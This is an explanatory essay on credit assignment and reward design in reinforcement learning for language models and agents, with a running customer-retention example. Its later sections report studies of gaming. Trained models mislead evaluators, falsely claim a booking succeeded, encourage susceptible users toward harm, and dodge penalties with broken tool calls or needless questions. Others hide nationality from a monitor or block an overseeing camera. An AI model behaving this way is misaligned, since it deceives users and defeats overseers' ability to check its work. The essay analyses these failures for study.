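The estimated value of the next position can be a better guide than the actual outcome. Sutton explains this with a board game. A player reaches a position they have never seen before, then one they know leads to a loss 90% of the time, and then wins anyway. The win was mostly luck, so it is better to rate the new position as bad, based on the position that followed, than as excellent, based on the win.

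Sutton tested this on random walks along a row of five positions. Each walk started in the middle and moved left or right with equal probability until it left the row. The task was to estimate the chance of leaving on the right from each position. Over 100 training sets of ten walks each, λ = 1 gave the worst estimates. When the program went through each training set repeatedly until its estimates settled, λ = 0 was best. After a single pass, the best value was about 0.3, because with λ = 0 the outcome's effect on the estimates moves back only one step per pass. For learning from an existing database, Sutton suggested working backwards from the end of each sequence, so that the outcome affects estimates all the way to the beginning in one pass.

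The method relies on the recorded situation containing everything relevant. In Sutton's counterexample, a player who reaches the bad position from the new one always wins, but temporal-difference learning would wrongly mark the new position as bad. The desk would make a similar mistake if the situation recorded at the time of the discount left out the refund policy pasted earlier, and customers who had received that policy were less likely to accept the discount.

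A fixed log may also lack the intermediate steps. If the desk stored only the customer's first message and the six-month result, it cannot estimate the value of any situation in between. Even a complete log only gives the value of continuing as the logging policy did. Estimating the value of a different policy requires methods such as Q-learning, with the pessimism needed for a fixed log.

### Comparing a message with its alternatives

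To choose a message, the desk needs to know how much better it is than the alternatives in the same situation. The advantage of action a in situation s is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q is the Q-function of the current policy, and V(s) is its average over the actions that the policy might take. If customers in the situation after the third message stay 45% of the time overall, and 75% of the time when the desk offers a discount, the discount has an advantage of 0.30. A single change in value is a noisy measurement of the advantage, because it also includes whatever the customer happened to reveal.

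Developers often use such estimates to turn one final outcome into a reward for each step. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved that advantages are safe for this purpose but Q-values are not. For example, suppose the desk's current policy sends a discount and then a reminder, which keeps 60% of customers. If it offered a pause first, its usual second message would keep only 30%, but an offer of help would keep 80%.

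| Plan | True retention | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount, then reminder | 0.60 | 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Pause, then help | 0.80 | 0.30 + 0.80 = 1.10 | −0.30 + 0.50 = +0.20 |

A policy trained on the sum of Q-values would choose the worse plan. The Q-value of the first message is calculated as if the desk will continue with its current second message, and it stays in the sum even when the plan changes the second message. With advantages, the intermediate values cancel as they did in the six-message example. The sum is then the plan's gain over the current policy, 0.80 − 0.60, so maximising it also maximises retention. Jia and colleagues point out that language models are commonly trained on approximate Q-values, although in theory this can produce the wrong policy.

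A common way to measure advantages is to try each action many times from the same situation and let the policy finish each time. With 100 continuations per action, each estimate has a standard error of about 5 points. A computer can do this for a half-solved mathematics problem, but the desk can't return a customer to the moment after the third message. Its log contains only one continuation of that conversation, so the desk has to combine customers who looked similar at that point, who may again differ in hidden ways.

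### Redistributing the return and working back from it

RUDDER ("return decomposition for delayed rewards"), which Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced in 2018, turns a late reward into a series of immediate ones. A neural network with a memory processes the situations and actions in order and predicts the return, or total reward of the sequence, at every step. Each step's reward is the change in that prediction. If the network made the same estimates as the desk's model, the six messages would get the credits in the last column of the first table.

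The new rewards add up to the same total as the old ones, so the best policy stays the same, but the program can learn from each step without waiting for the end. Because the network processes the whole sequence, it can connect an early decision directly to a late result instead of passing information about the result back one step at a time. Arjona-Medina and colleagues reported that RUDDER was much faster than temporal-difference learning on artificial tasks with long delays, and that it improved scores in Atari games, most clearly in those with delayed rewards.

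The network can assign credit only to decisions that vary. If every logged conversation included a discount, the network could not learn how much the discount contributed. The network also learns from correlations, so it would attribute the customers' anger to the pasted refund policy, as the desk's first model did.

Hindsight credit assignment, from Harutyunyan and colleagues in 2019, starts from the outcome instead. It asks how much more common an action is among sequences that ended in a certain way than it is in general. In one version, the credit for action a in a sequence with return z is

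[1 − π(a | s) / h(a | s, z)] × z,

where π(a | s) is the usual probability of the action in situation s, and h(a | s, z) is its probability among sequences that passed through s and had return z.

Suppose the desk's software offers the discount with probability 0.2 after the third message. Of 1,000 such conversations, 200 include the offer, and 150 of those customers stay. Of the other 800 customers, 300 stay. Of the 450 customers who stayed, 150 had been offered the discount, so h is one third. The credit for offering the discount is 1 − 0.2/0.333, or 0.4, when the customer stays and 0 when the customer leaves. Since 75% of customers offered the discount stay, the average credit is 0.30, the same advantage as before.

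The desk needed to know the propensity, 0.2 in this case, and logs of human decisions usually don't record propensities. It also needed enough conversations with each outcome to estimate h, which is harder when the outcome can take many values or the situations are long texts. Because h depends on the policy that produced the conversations, the desk needs new conversations or has to reweight the old ones once it changes its policy.

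### Scoring whole attempts against each other

Much language-model training on checkable answers uses a simpler method. GRPO, the algorithm that led to exaggerated forecasts in an earlier example, has the model attempt the same task several times. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and assigns the same result to every token in that attempt.

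If three of eight attempts at a programming task pass the tests, the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives every token in a successful attempt a score of +1.29 and every token in a failed one −0.77. Subtracting the average corrects for the difficulty of the task, because an easy task has a high average. But it doesn't divide the credit within an attempt, so useless detours in a successful attempt get the same score as the step that solved the problem.

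The method learns nothing from a group in which all attempts succeed or all fail. If a model solves a task 1% of the time, all the attempts in a group of eight will fail 92% of the time.

GRPO requires several scored attempts from the same starting point, which a fixed log rarely contains. The desk has one conversation with each customer. It could compare eight customers who made similar complaints, but differences between the customers would affect the scores.

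### Judging the answer or judging each step

All of these methods try to infer information about individual steps from the final result. Process supervision provides that information directly by scoring every step. At the desk, a supervisor would read the conversation and mark the second message as a mistake.

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared outcome supervision with process supervision on school mathematics problems in 2022. Models trained with outcome supervision alone got about as many final answers right and needed fewer labels. However, avoiding correct answers with faulty steps required either labels for the steps or a reward model that imitated such labels. Their best system reduced the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning from 14.0% in earlier work to 3.4%.

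In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with harder problems and a stronger model. They trained two kinds of verifier, models that estimate whether a solution is correct. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), one kind learned to predict the result of an automatic check of the final answer, and the other learned to predict a person's judgement of each step. When the researchers used the verifiers to pick the best of many solutions to each problem, the verifier trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the one trained on final answers.

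The people who labelled the steps stopped at the first mistake. For a correct solution, the two kinds of label therefore contain nearly the same information. For an incorrect one, both show that there is a mistake, but the step labels also show where the first one is.

The experiment compared ways to choose between finished solutions, so it doesn't show that step labels are better for training the model that writes the solutions. The later success of DeepSeek R1, which learned from whether its final answers were correct, suggests that step labels aren't necessary for strong mathematical reasoning. They may still reduce the number of attempts a model needs to learn, or make its reasoning sounder.

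### When one label for a whole sequence is enough

Researchers had generally assumed that learning from outcomes needs far more data than learning from step rewards, because a new policy's whole sequences may be extremely rare in the log. Jia and colleagues showed that this isn't necessarily so. Suppose each message adds a fixed amount to a customer's value, and the desk has recorded only the totals:

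- **Discount, then reminder:** $10.
- **Discount, then help:** $40.
- **Pause, then reminder:** $30.

Replacing the reminder with help adds $30, so a pause followed by help should be worth $60, although no customer received that combination. The totals don't determine how to divide the first $10 between the discount and the reminder. But every plan contains one first message and one second message, so the division doesn't affect which plan is best.

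Jia and colleagues turn this idea into a general method. They use half of the log to fit a reward for each step, so that the step rewards in each sequence add up to its recorded total. The fitted model then fills in the missing step rewards in the other half, and any offline algorithm can learn from the result. Errors that cancel in the log, for example if one message's reward is $20 too high and the next $20 too low, may not cancel under a new policy. They prove that this can't happen often if many different sequences pass through the same situations, because errors that cancel in one combination will show up in another.

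The amount of data needed therefore depends on how well the log covers individual steps, not whole sequences. In the earlier plan of ten monthly messages, the coverage ratio was 2 for individual steps and 1,024 for whole sequences. But the proof also multiplies the ratio for steps by the cube of the number of steps. If we ignore constants, this gives 2,000 for ten messages, which is no improvement on 1,024, and 16,000 for twenty messages, compared with about a million for whole sequences.

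The advantage disappears when the situation includes everything written so far, as it usually does for a language model. Only one sequence of tokens leads to each such situation, so covering the steps is as hard as covering the sequences. The desk could avoid this by describing each conversation by a few features, such as the customer's complaint and the last offer, if those features contain what matters.

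In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie work out how much more data is needed when step rewards are missing. With H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and reasonable coverage, their algorithm OPAC needs roughly H⁴/ε² sequences to come within ε of the best total reward. They also prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from constants and logarithms. The known minimum with a reward for every step is H³/ε², so for ten steps, having only one label per sequence multiplies the minimum by about ten. Their worst case has only two actions at each step and a fully predictable sequence of situations, so the need for extra data comes entirely from combining the rewards into one number.

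Comparisons can add large constants to such bounds. In Jia and colleagues' version, the error includes a factor of e^(2V), where V is the range of possible total rewards. If V is 5, the factor is about 22,000. This reflects the earlier problem that a difference of 5 is hard to tell from one of 10, because the better sequence wins almost every comparison in both cases.

These results assume that rewards add up. Ren and Xie also study tasks that succeed only if every step is right, such as writing a proof. Suppose each step has one right and one wrong option, and the logged choices were random. A sequence of 20 steps then succeeds about once in a million attempts, and a failure doesn't show which steps were wrong. Their theorem implies that any offline method needs at least about 260,000 sequences to guarantee an expected success rate within an eighth of the best possible. If someone labelled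 every step as right or wrong, one sequence would be enough, because whenever a step was labelled wrong, the other option would have to be right.

Language models still learn when only their final answers are checked, probably because they start with a good policy and can keep producing new attempts. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time completes the whole task about 12% of the time, so eight attempts have about a 65% chance of including at least one success.

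For tasks that fall between sums and all-or-nothing outcomes, Ren and Xie identify two quantities that determine the difficulty. These are how much information about the step rewards survives in the final outcome, and how much survives in the targets that the algorithm uses to plan ahead. Their method for such tasks requires knowing the rule that combines the steps. That is realistic for a proof but not for the desk, because nobody knows how six messages combine into a customer's decision to stay.

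### Hints for long agent runs

AI agents that write software or use websites can take hundreds of actions before anyone checks the result. GiGPO, a method published by Feng and colleagues in 2025, finds situations that occur in more than one attempt at a task, such as the same web page, and compares what followed the different actions taken there. This scores each step separately without extra attempts, and the researchers reported better results than GRPO on simulated household and shopping tasks. The method works best where situations repeat exactly, which seldom happens in long conversations.

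Cursor used written hints to train Composer 2.5, a coding model it released in May 2026. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that a single attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so the final reward is a very noisy guide to which decision helped or hurt. For example, the model may call a tool that doesn't exist, get the error "Tool not found" and then make hundreds of valid calls. The mistake hardly changes the final reward. If the attempt succeeds, giving every decision equal credit even makes the mistaken call more likely next time.

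Cursor corrects a mistake where it happened, much as OpenClaw-RL did with hints taken from users' replies. It inserts a short hint, such as a reminder listing the available tools, just before the faulty message. Training then moves the probabilities the model assigns without the hint towards those it assigns with the hint, for that message only.

Suppose the model originally gave the missing tool a probability of 0.6 and a suitable one 0.3. With the hint, these might become 0.05 and 0.85. Training moves the original probabilities toward the hinted ones, so that the model eventually chooses a suitable tool without the hint. Training still uses the final reward for the rest of the attempt.

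In the six-message conversation, a hint before the second message might be "Don't quote the refund policy unless the customer asks about refunds". Training would then correct that message even though the customer stayed.

Cursor doesn't report how much the hints improved the model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63 on an independent index of coding agents, behind Claude Opus 4.7 at 67 and GPT-5.5 at 65. But Cursor also trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor, so the score can't be attributed to the hints.

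The method also depends on someone or something recognising the mistake and knowing a better alternative. This is easy when a tool is missing, because the error message appears immediately. Cursor also used hints for coding style and communication, where choosing a hint takes judgement. A wrong hint would train the model towards the wrong behaviour, and the final reward would be too noisy to correct this quickly.

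The hints are useful partly because text can contain more information than a score. A pass or fail contains at most one bit, while identifying one faulty call among 300 can provide up to 8.2 bits, even without an explanation of what to do instead. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* argues that when each attempt takes a lot of resources, written comments save far more than they require. It describes Feedback Descent, a method that uses comments to improve a text such as a prompt or the description of a molecule. Its developers report that it outperforms specialised reinforcement learning methods in molecular design and prompt optimisation.

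### One label for a whole reply

RLHF has the same problem on a smaller scale, because a rater's choice between two replies covers every sentence in them. If the rater prefers reply B, which confirms the cancellation but gives the wrong last day of access, the comparison doesn't record the error.

Direct preference optimisation then raises the probability of the whole reply, including the wrong date. Its loss depends on the sum of the tokens' log probabilities, so every token in B gets the same weight, β × (1 − the predicted chance that B wins). With β = 0.5 and a predicted chance of 0.69, the weight is 0.155 for the useful sentences and the wrong date alike. Ordinary RLHF usually gives one score to the finished reply, and a value function can divide that score among the tokens. But the value function can penalise the date only if the reward model has learned from other comparisons that wrong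 dates lower the score.

The problem is smaller for a single reply than for the desk's conversations, because a reply is usually a few hundred tokens long and no customer acts between tokens. A reward model can also score thousands of new replies in minutes, so many of the errors average out.

A rater can also mark which part of an answer is faulty. In 2023, Zeqiu Wu and colleagues asked people to mark which passages of long answers were irrelevant or false, and where information was missing. They trained a separate reward model for each kind of error and got better results than they did using preferences between whole answers. A rater could similarly mark the date in reply B, or the refund policy in the six-message conversation, without waiting six months.

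Such a mark is still a prediction about what caused the harm. A supervisor may blame the refund policy because it reads badly, when the customer was upset about the price. The desk could test this by leaving the policy out of randomly chosen conversations. If the true effect is as large as the estimated 22 points, about 150 conversations would probably be enough to detect it.

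## How each signal is gamed

Accurate credit assignment helps training find whatever raises the reward, including behaviour nobody wanted. Suppose the desk rewards its policy for retention, and one reply in a hundred tells the customer to phone during office hours to confirm the cancellation. The usual reply keeps 60% of customers, while the phone reply keeps 80% because some people never get round to calling. Under the RLHF objective, this 0.2 difference in reward multiplies the odds of the phone reply by e^(0.2/β). Its share of replies rises from 1% to 36% with β = 0.05, and to 99.6% with β = 0.02.

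The log is accurate. The extra 20 customers in every hundred were still subscribed after six months, and each paid $90 for a service they had tried to leave. Retention usually reflects the value of the service, because people who like it stay. The phone reply raises retention without making the service more valuable, but the log doesn't record why people stayed, so training favours the reply.

Both kinds of signal fail this way. A measure and its aim agree on most ordinary behaviour, but optimisation searches for high scores, and some of the highest come from behaviour on which the two disagree. Human feedback can be gamed through the rater's false beliefs. The vague discount reply scores well because the rater wrongly expects the lower price to last. Outcome metrics can be gamed through what they omit, which here is whether the people who stayed wanted to stay. A rater who read the phone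 reply would probably reject it. An unpaid bill, in turn, is recorded as unpaid however flattering the reply was.

### Over-optimised reward models

A policy trained with RLHF can exploit errors in the reward model as well as errors by the raters. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect of reward model errors. Because human labels would have cost too much, a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people and labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" models on most of these labels, optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

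One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, where the policy writes n replies and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score then followed

gold score = d × (a − b × d),

where a and b are fitted constants. For reinforcement learning, b × ln d replaced b × d. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25, when the program picks from about 1,400 replies. Picking from 60,000 gives only 1.16, even though the chosen reply has a higher proxy score.

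Purely random errors wouldn't produce this fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the expected gold gain is the proxy gain multiplied by

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the gold score and the proxy's error have equal variances, half of every gain in the proxy score is real, however hard one optimises. A falling gold score therefore suggests that the errors follow some other pattern. For example, the proxy may badly overrate a type of reply that the policy seldom wrote before training.

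Training the proxy on more comparisons made the problem less severe, but with fewer than about 2,000, the proxy did hardly better than guessing. Penalizing drift from the starting policy had the same effect as stopping early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from that policy, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train no separate reward model, such as DPO. It used GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods well.

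Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. The best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to

√(min(ln M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K passes about ln M, moving further from the starting policy can't raise this limit and risks over-optimising. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles ln M, which raises the limit by only 41%. The theory treats the rewards of different replies as independent draws from a normal distribution, which real replies are not. Even so, the formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons closely, explaining 97% to 99% of the variation. Buying more comparisons therefore looks like a slow way to make strong optimisation safe. In all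 three studies a language model defined the true reward, so none of them measured the distance from what people want.

### Answers that convince without being right

A perfect model of the raters would still reproduce their mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with human evaluators on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to judge whether the choice was correct. In the other, a model wrote a program, and evaluators with programming experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts.

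| Reward in training | Change in approval | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. After training, the reading model invented more plausible evidence and kept its arguments consistent, whereas the original model's arguments sometimes switched from one answer to the other partway through. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code that still passed the evaluators' own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58%, but the trained model's program passed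 the evaluator's first test and the original model's failed it.

The programming reward was strictly an outcome, because it came from running tests. Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this standard because their evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. A policy can game a shallow check in the same way whether a person or a computer performs it.

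When the researchers instead trained on true correctness, the models' answers improved, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. The models had only 7 billion parameters, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors. But developers often rely on quick judgements, and the evaluators who saw the trained model's programs spent slightly longer on them.

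### Targeting the users who can be swayed

Ratings from users add a danger that is mostly absent with paid raters, because the model can learn something from a conversation about the person who will rate it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Each round of training used conversations with the latest version of the model.

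In one setting, the model tried to book a trip with a tool that returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and disliked being told about it, so the model learned to claim the booking had succeeded. In another, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and some rewarded the model for encouraging them. The model began giving harmful replies within a few rounds, although it had started with safety training.

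The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the second setting responsive to harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and still gave the others suitable advice. Some invented ratings show why training leads there:

| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone (ordinary users rate it 0.8, susceptible ones 0.2) | 0.788 |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone (ordinary users rate it 0.1, susceptible ones 0.9) | 0.116 |
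| Good advice for ordinary users, encouragement for susceptible ones | 0.802 |

The third policy has the highest average, and a company tracking that average would see it rise by only 0.014. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the change either, since the trained model scored no differently from the original when 2% of users were susceptible.

Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users' instructions, so their experiment can't show how many real people would reward such replies. It does show that a model can learn to single out the users who reward them, even when those users are a small minority. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 showed that ratings from real users can also favour flattery, but it didn't show that the model had singled anyone out.

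### Cursor's training on live use

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) is Cursor's own account of how it trains its coding model Composer on live use, what the training achieved, and two ways Composer learned to avoid penalties.

Each cycle has four stages:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current version, and software converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
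2. Training adjusts the model's weights.
3. The new version goes through a set of tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, to catch any significant decline.
4. If it passes, Cursor releases it to users.

A cycle takes about five hours, so several new versions can appear in a day. As a result, the data comes from a policy close to the one being trained. Jackson and colleagues say that older data would make over-optimisation more likely, which fits the earlier findings on fresh comparisons. The rewards are noisy, so each update needs a large batch.

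Cursor used A/B tests to measure the gains for Composer 1.5. The model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses took 10.3% less time. The account includes no sample sizes or margins of error. Its only detail about the rewards is that part of the reward came from the model's edits.

The training data originally left out examples with invalid tool calls, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make a broken call on tasks it would probably fail, which avoided the negative reward. Suppose an attempt at a hard task succeeds 30% of the time, and the reward is +1 for success and −1 for failure. A real attempt gets −0.4 on average, while a discarded one gets no reward. Training makes real attempts less likely, so broken calls can become more likely. The bank's repayment records were missing for a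 similar reason, but here the policy learned to cause the missing data. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

Composer's other trick, which was harder to spot, was to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky changes. It could be penalised for bad edits but not for code it hadn't written. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did nothing to discourage unnecessary ones. If a kept edit earns +1, a rejected one −1 and a question 0, the model maximises its expected reward by asking whenever an edit has less than a 50% chance of being kept. A penalty of 0.2 per question would lower that threshold to 40%. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the share of edits was falling, and changed the reward until the share stabilised. It hasn't published the new formula.

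Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming is a greater risk in live training but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but in live training, users who need working code will object. Users can object only to faults they notice in time. Composer's users typically responded within an hour, so an edit with a security hole that surfaces a year later would probably have earned a good reward.

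### Training to win sales and votes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when models compete for an audience. They had Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from political candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay truthful. For each item, 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, read two messages, wrote down their thoughts and chose one of the messages.

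One training method had the model imitate the messages that most of the audience preferred. The other also had it predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then compared each trained model with the original on 1,024 new items per task, and used GPT-4o to look for false or harmful content. Some of their results were:

| Task and model | Training | Contests won against the original | Fault | Before → after |
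|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | Choices and comments | 55.9% | Misrepresented product | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | Choices only | 50.1% | Misrepresented product | 0.91% → 1.43% |
| Elections, Llama | Choices and comments | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | Choices and comments | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | Choices and comments | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% → 5.53% |

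El and Zou measured five faults in each of two models, and nine of the ten combinations got worse. But the size of the increase varied a lot. Llama produced about three more misleading sales pitches out of 1,024, which could be chance, while the number of Qwen's social media posts with false claims rose from about 17 to 49. Qwen's sales pitches also became more misleading, but they didn't win any more customers.

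Human participants chose the trained Llama's product description over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). They said which description would make them more likely to buy, but nobody bought anything. The training signal was also a stated choice between two messages, so it was closer to human feedback than to a sales log. A log of real purchases would still have much the same weakness unless the reward also counted returns.

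### Rewarding steps that a person approves

Researchers have proposed opposite remedies for gaming. In their 2025 chapter "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton want agents' rewards to come from the consequences of their actions in the world, not from people's judgements in advance. Stuhlmüller and Byun argued in 2022 for rewarding steps that people can understand and approve. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turned a version of that idea into a training method.

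MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Where ordinary reinforcement learning adds expected future rewards to the reward an action brings now, MONA chooses each action to maximise

reward now + approval.

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much an action will help later, made without seeing what follows. The policy can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

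Suppose the desk asks the customer in its first message to tick a box marked "keep my settings", then treats the tick as consent to renew in its second. Training on retention would reward the first message for the renewal. Under MONA, the reward for the first message depends only on how valuable a supervisor thinks it is, and a supervisor would see little value in asking for the tick.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The researchers told it to act as a bad programmer at the start, so that training had something to improve. A language model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, Gemini wrote correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same expected output, and then code that passed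 them without solving the problem. MONA produced a lower training reward but better results on separate, high-quality tests.

In the second setting, which was loan decisions, the model first summarised an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided using only the summary. In the invented data, the right decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality every time. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through tone, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality didn't catch this. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect its decisions.

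The third was a small grid where an agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 for every step. A camera ended the game after one box, but the agent could block its view with the other box and then push both in. The point for a second box made up for as many as 100 extra steps, so an agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera, while the MONA agent pushed in only one box.

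Approval prevented gaming only when it didn't depend on outcomes. In another loan experiment, the researchers calculated approval by passing each summary to a fixed copy of the model and scoring the resulting decision. The trained model soon learned again to hide hints of nationality in its summaries, because the copy responded to them.

### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides can accept that people miss some good actions. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A policy rewarded for human approval would have had little chance of learning it. Farquhar and colleagues admit this drawback, and it is the best argument for Silver and Sutton's position, because an agent that learns from consequences can become better than the people judging it.

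But Go has a perfect reward, since winning is the whole aim, while retention is an imperfect one. If the desk's policy finds a strange sequence of messages that keeps 90% of customers, it may have learned something about customers or found a new way to obstruct them. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people can't reliably tell these cases apart once strategies become too complex to follow. So whether outcomes are a better guide than human feedback depends on how much the recorded outcome leaves out.

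Developers can notice a bad reward and repair it, as Cursor did twice. Farquhar and colleagues consider monitoring and repair the better choice for current systems and don't recommend MONA for them, but they worry that a capable system trained against a monitor will learn to evade it. The loan experiment supports this only in part, because the model could learn to conceal information even without a penalty for disclosing it. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still concealed nationality.

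Steven Byrnes, in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees with Silver and Sutton that future AI will have more in common with MuZero, a game-playing system from 2019, than with language models. He strongly rejects their claim to already know, in broad outline, how to make such systems follow human commands or care about human welfare. If he is right, grounding rewards in consequences could make a system more capable without making its aims safer.

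The case for approval also rests on a weak premise, that the overseer can judge a single step. Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted most of the trained reading models' wrong answers, and each answer was a single step. MONA doesn't address this, so the policy still has an incentive to mislead whoever approves the current action. In the programming setting, MONA also can't prevent code that just stores the expected answer to each test. Farquhar and colleagues reply that gaming within one step is usually easier to detect, and that developers can make the steps smaller. Hindsight ratings help with misleading single answers, but Farquhar and colleagues object that showing the overseer what followed brings back the incentive to set up later gaming.

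Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo's 2020 objection to myopic training, which is that a model may learn to pursue its own goals even if training never rewards long plans. They concede that MONA removes an incentive but does not guarantee how the model will behave. Their evidence is also narrow, since both language-model experiments had only two steps.

### Combining outcomes and judgements

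Outcomes and judgements have different weaknesses, so combining them can block some forms of gaming. Suppose the phone reply has a retention of 0.80 and an approval score of 0.1, and a frank discount offer has 0.65 and 0.9. If the reward is a weighted average of retention and approval, the frank offer wins unless retention has more than 84% of the weight. A supervisor could also veto the phone reply. But suppose the vague discount reply has a retention of 0.70 and an approval score of 0.9, because the supervisor has forgotten that the price goes back up. It then beats the frank offer whenever retention has any weight, and the supervisor would not veto it because they approve of it.

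Williams and colleagues tested a veto by having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but not reliably. In the booking setting, the model stopped claiming false successes but learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination, and the filter missed this subtler behaviour. Mixing in human preference data about safety helped even less. Harmful behaviour persisted even when this data made up as much as 75% of the training set, although the models then looked safer on standard tests.

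Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model in simulated coding sessions with a combination of rewards. The main reward depends on the quality of the solution, including whether the code is correct, and smaller rewards cover coding style, communication and habits such as leaving a to-do list unfinished. Staff also monitored the model's behaviour during training, and when it began to write long stretches of reasoning in code comments, or stopped using any tool except the terminal, they added rewards to discourage this. Composer 2 scored well on coding benchmarks, but the report doesn't compare it with a version trained without these extra rewards, so their contribution is unknown.

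MONA also has intermediate versions, which count real rewards for the next few steps and use approval after that. In the grid experiment, longer horizons made the agent more likely to block the camera. But when the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents with very short horizons often failed to push in any box. Agents with moderate horizons could still solve the task without gaming. The right length depended on how accurate the approval was, and the researchers could find it easily only because they knew what gaming looked like in that small world.

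How the overseer is trained also affects gaming. Farquhar and colleagues rank ways to produce approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The ranking runs from a person's prediction to a full replay of what happened, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. A desk that adjusted its supervisors' scores every month to match retention would make approval depend more on outcomes. The supervisors would learn that the phone reply keeps customers, and might start to approve it. The desk could instead use refunds and complaints to find approved replies that had served customers badly, and have people investigate them before anyone changed the scores. Nobody appears to have tested how much gaming that would prevent.
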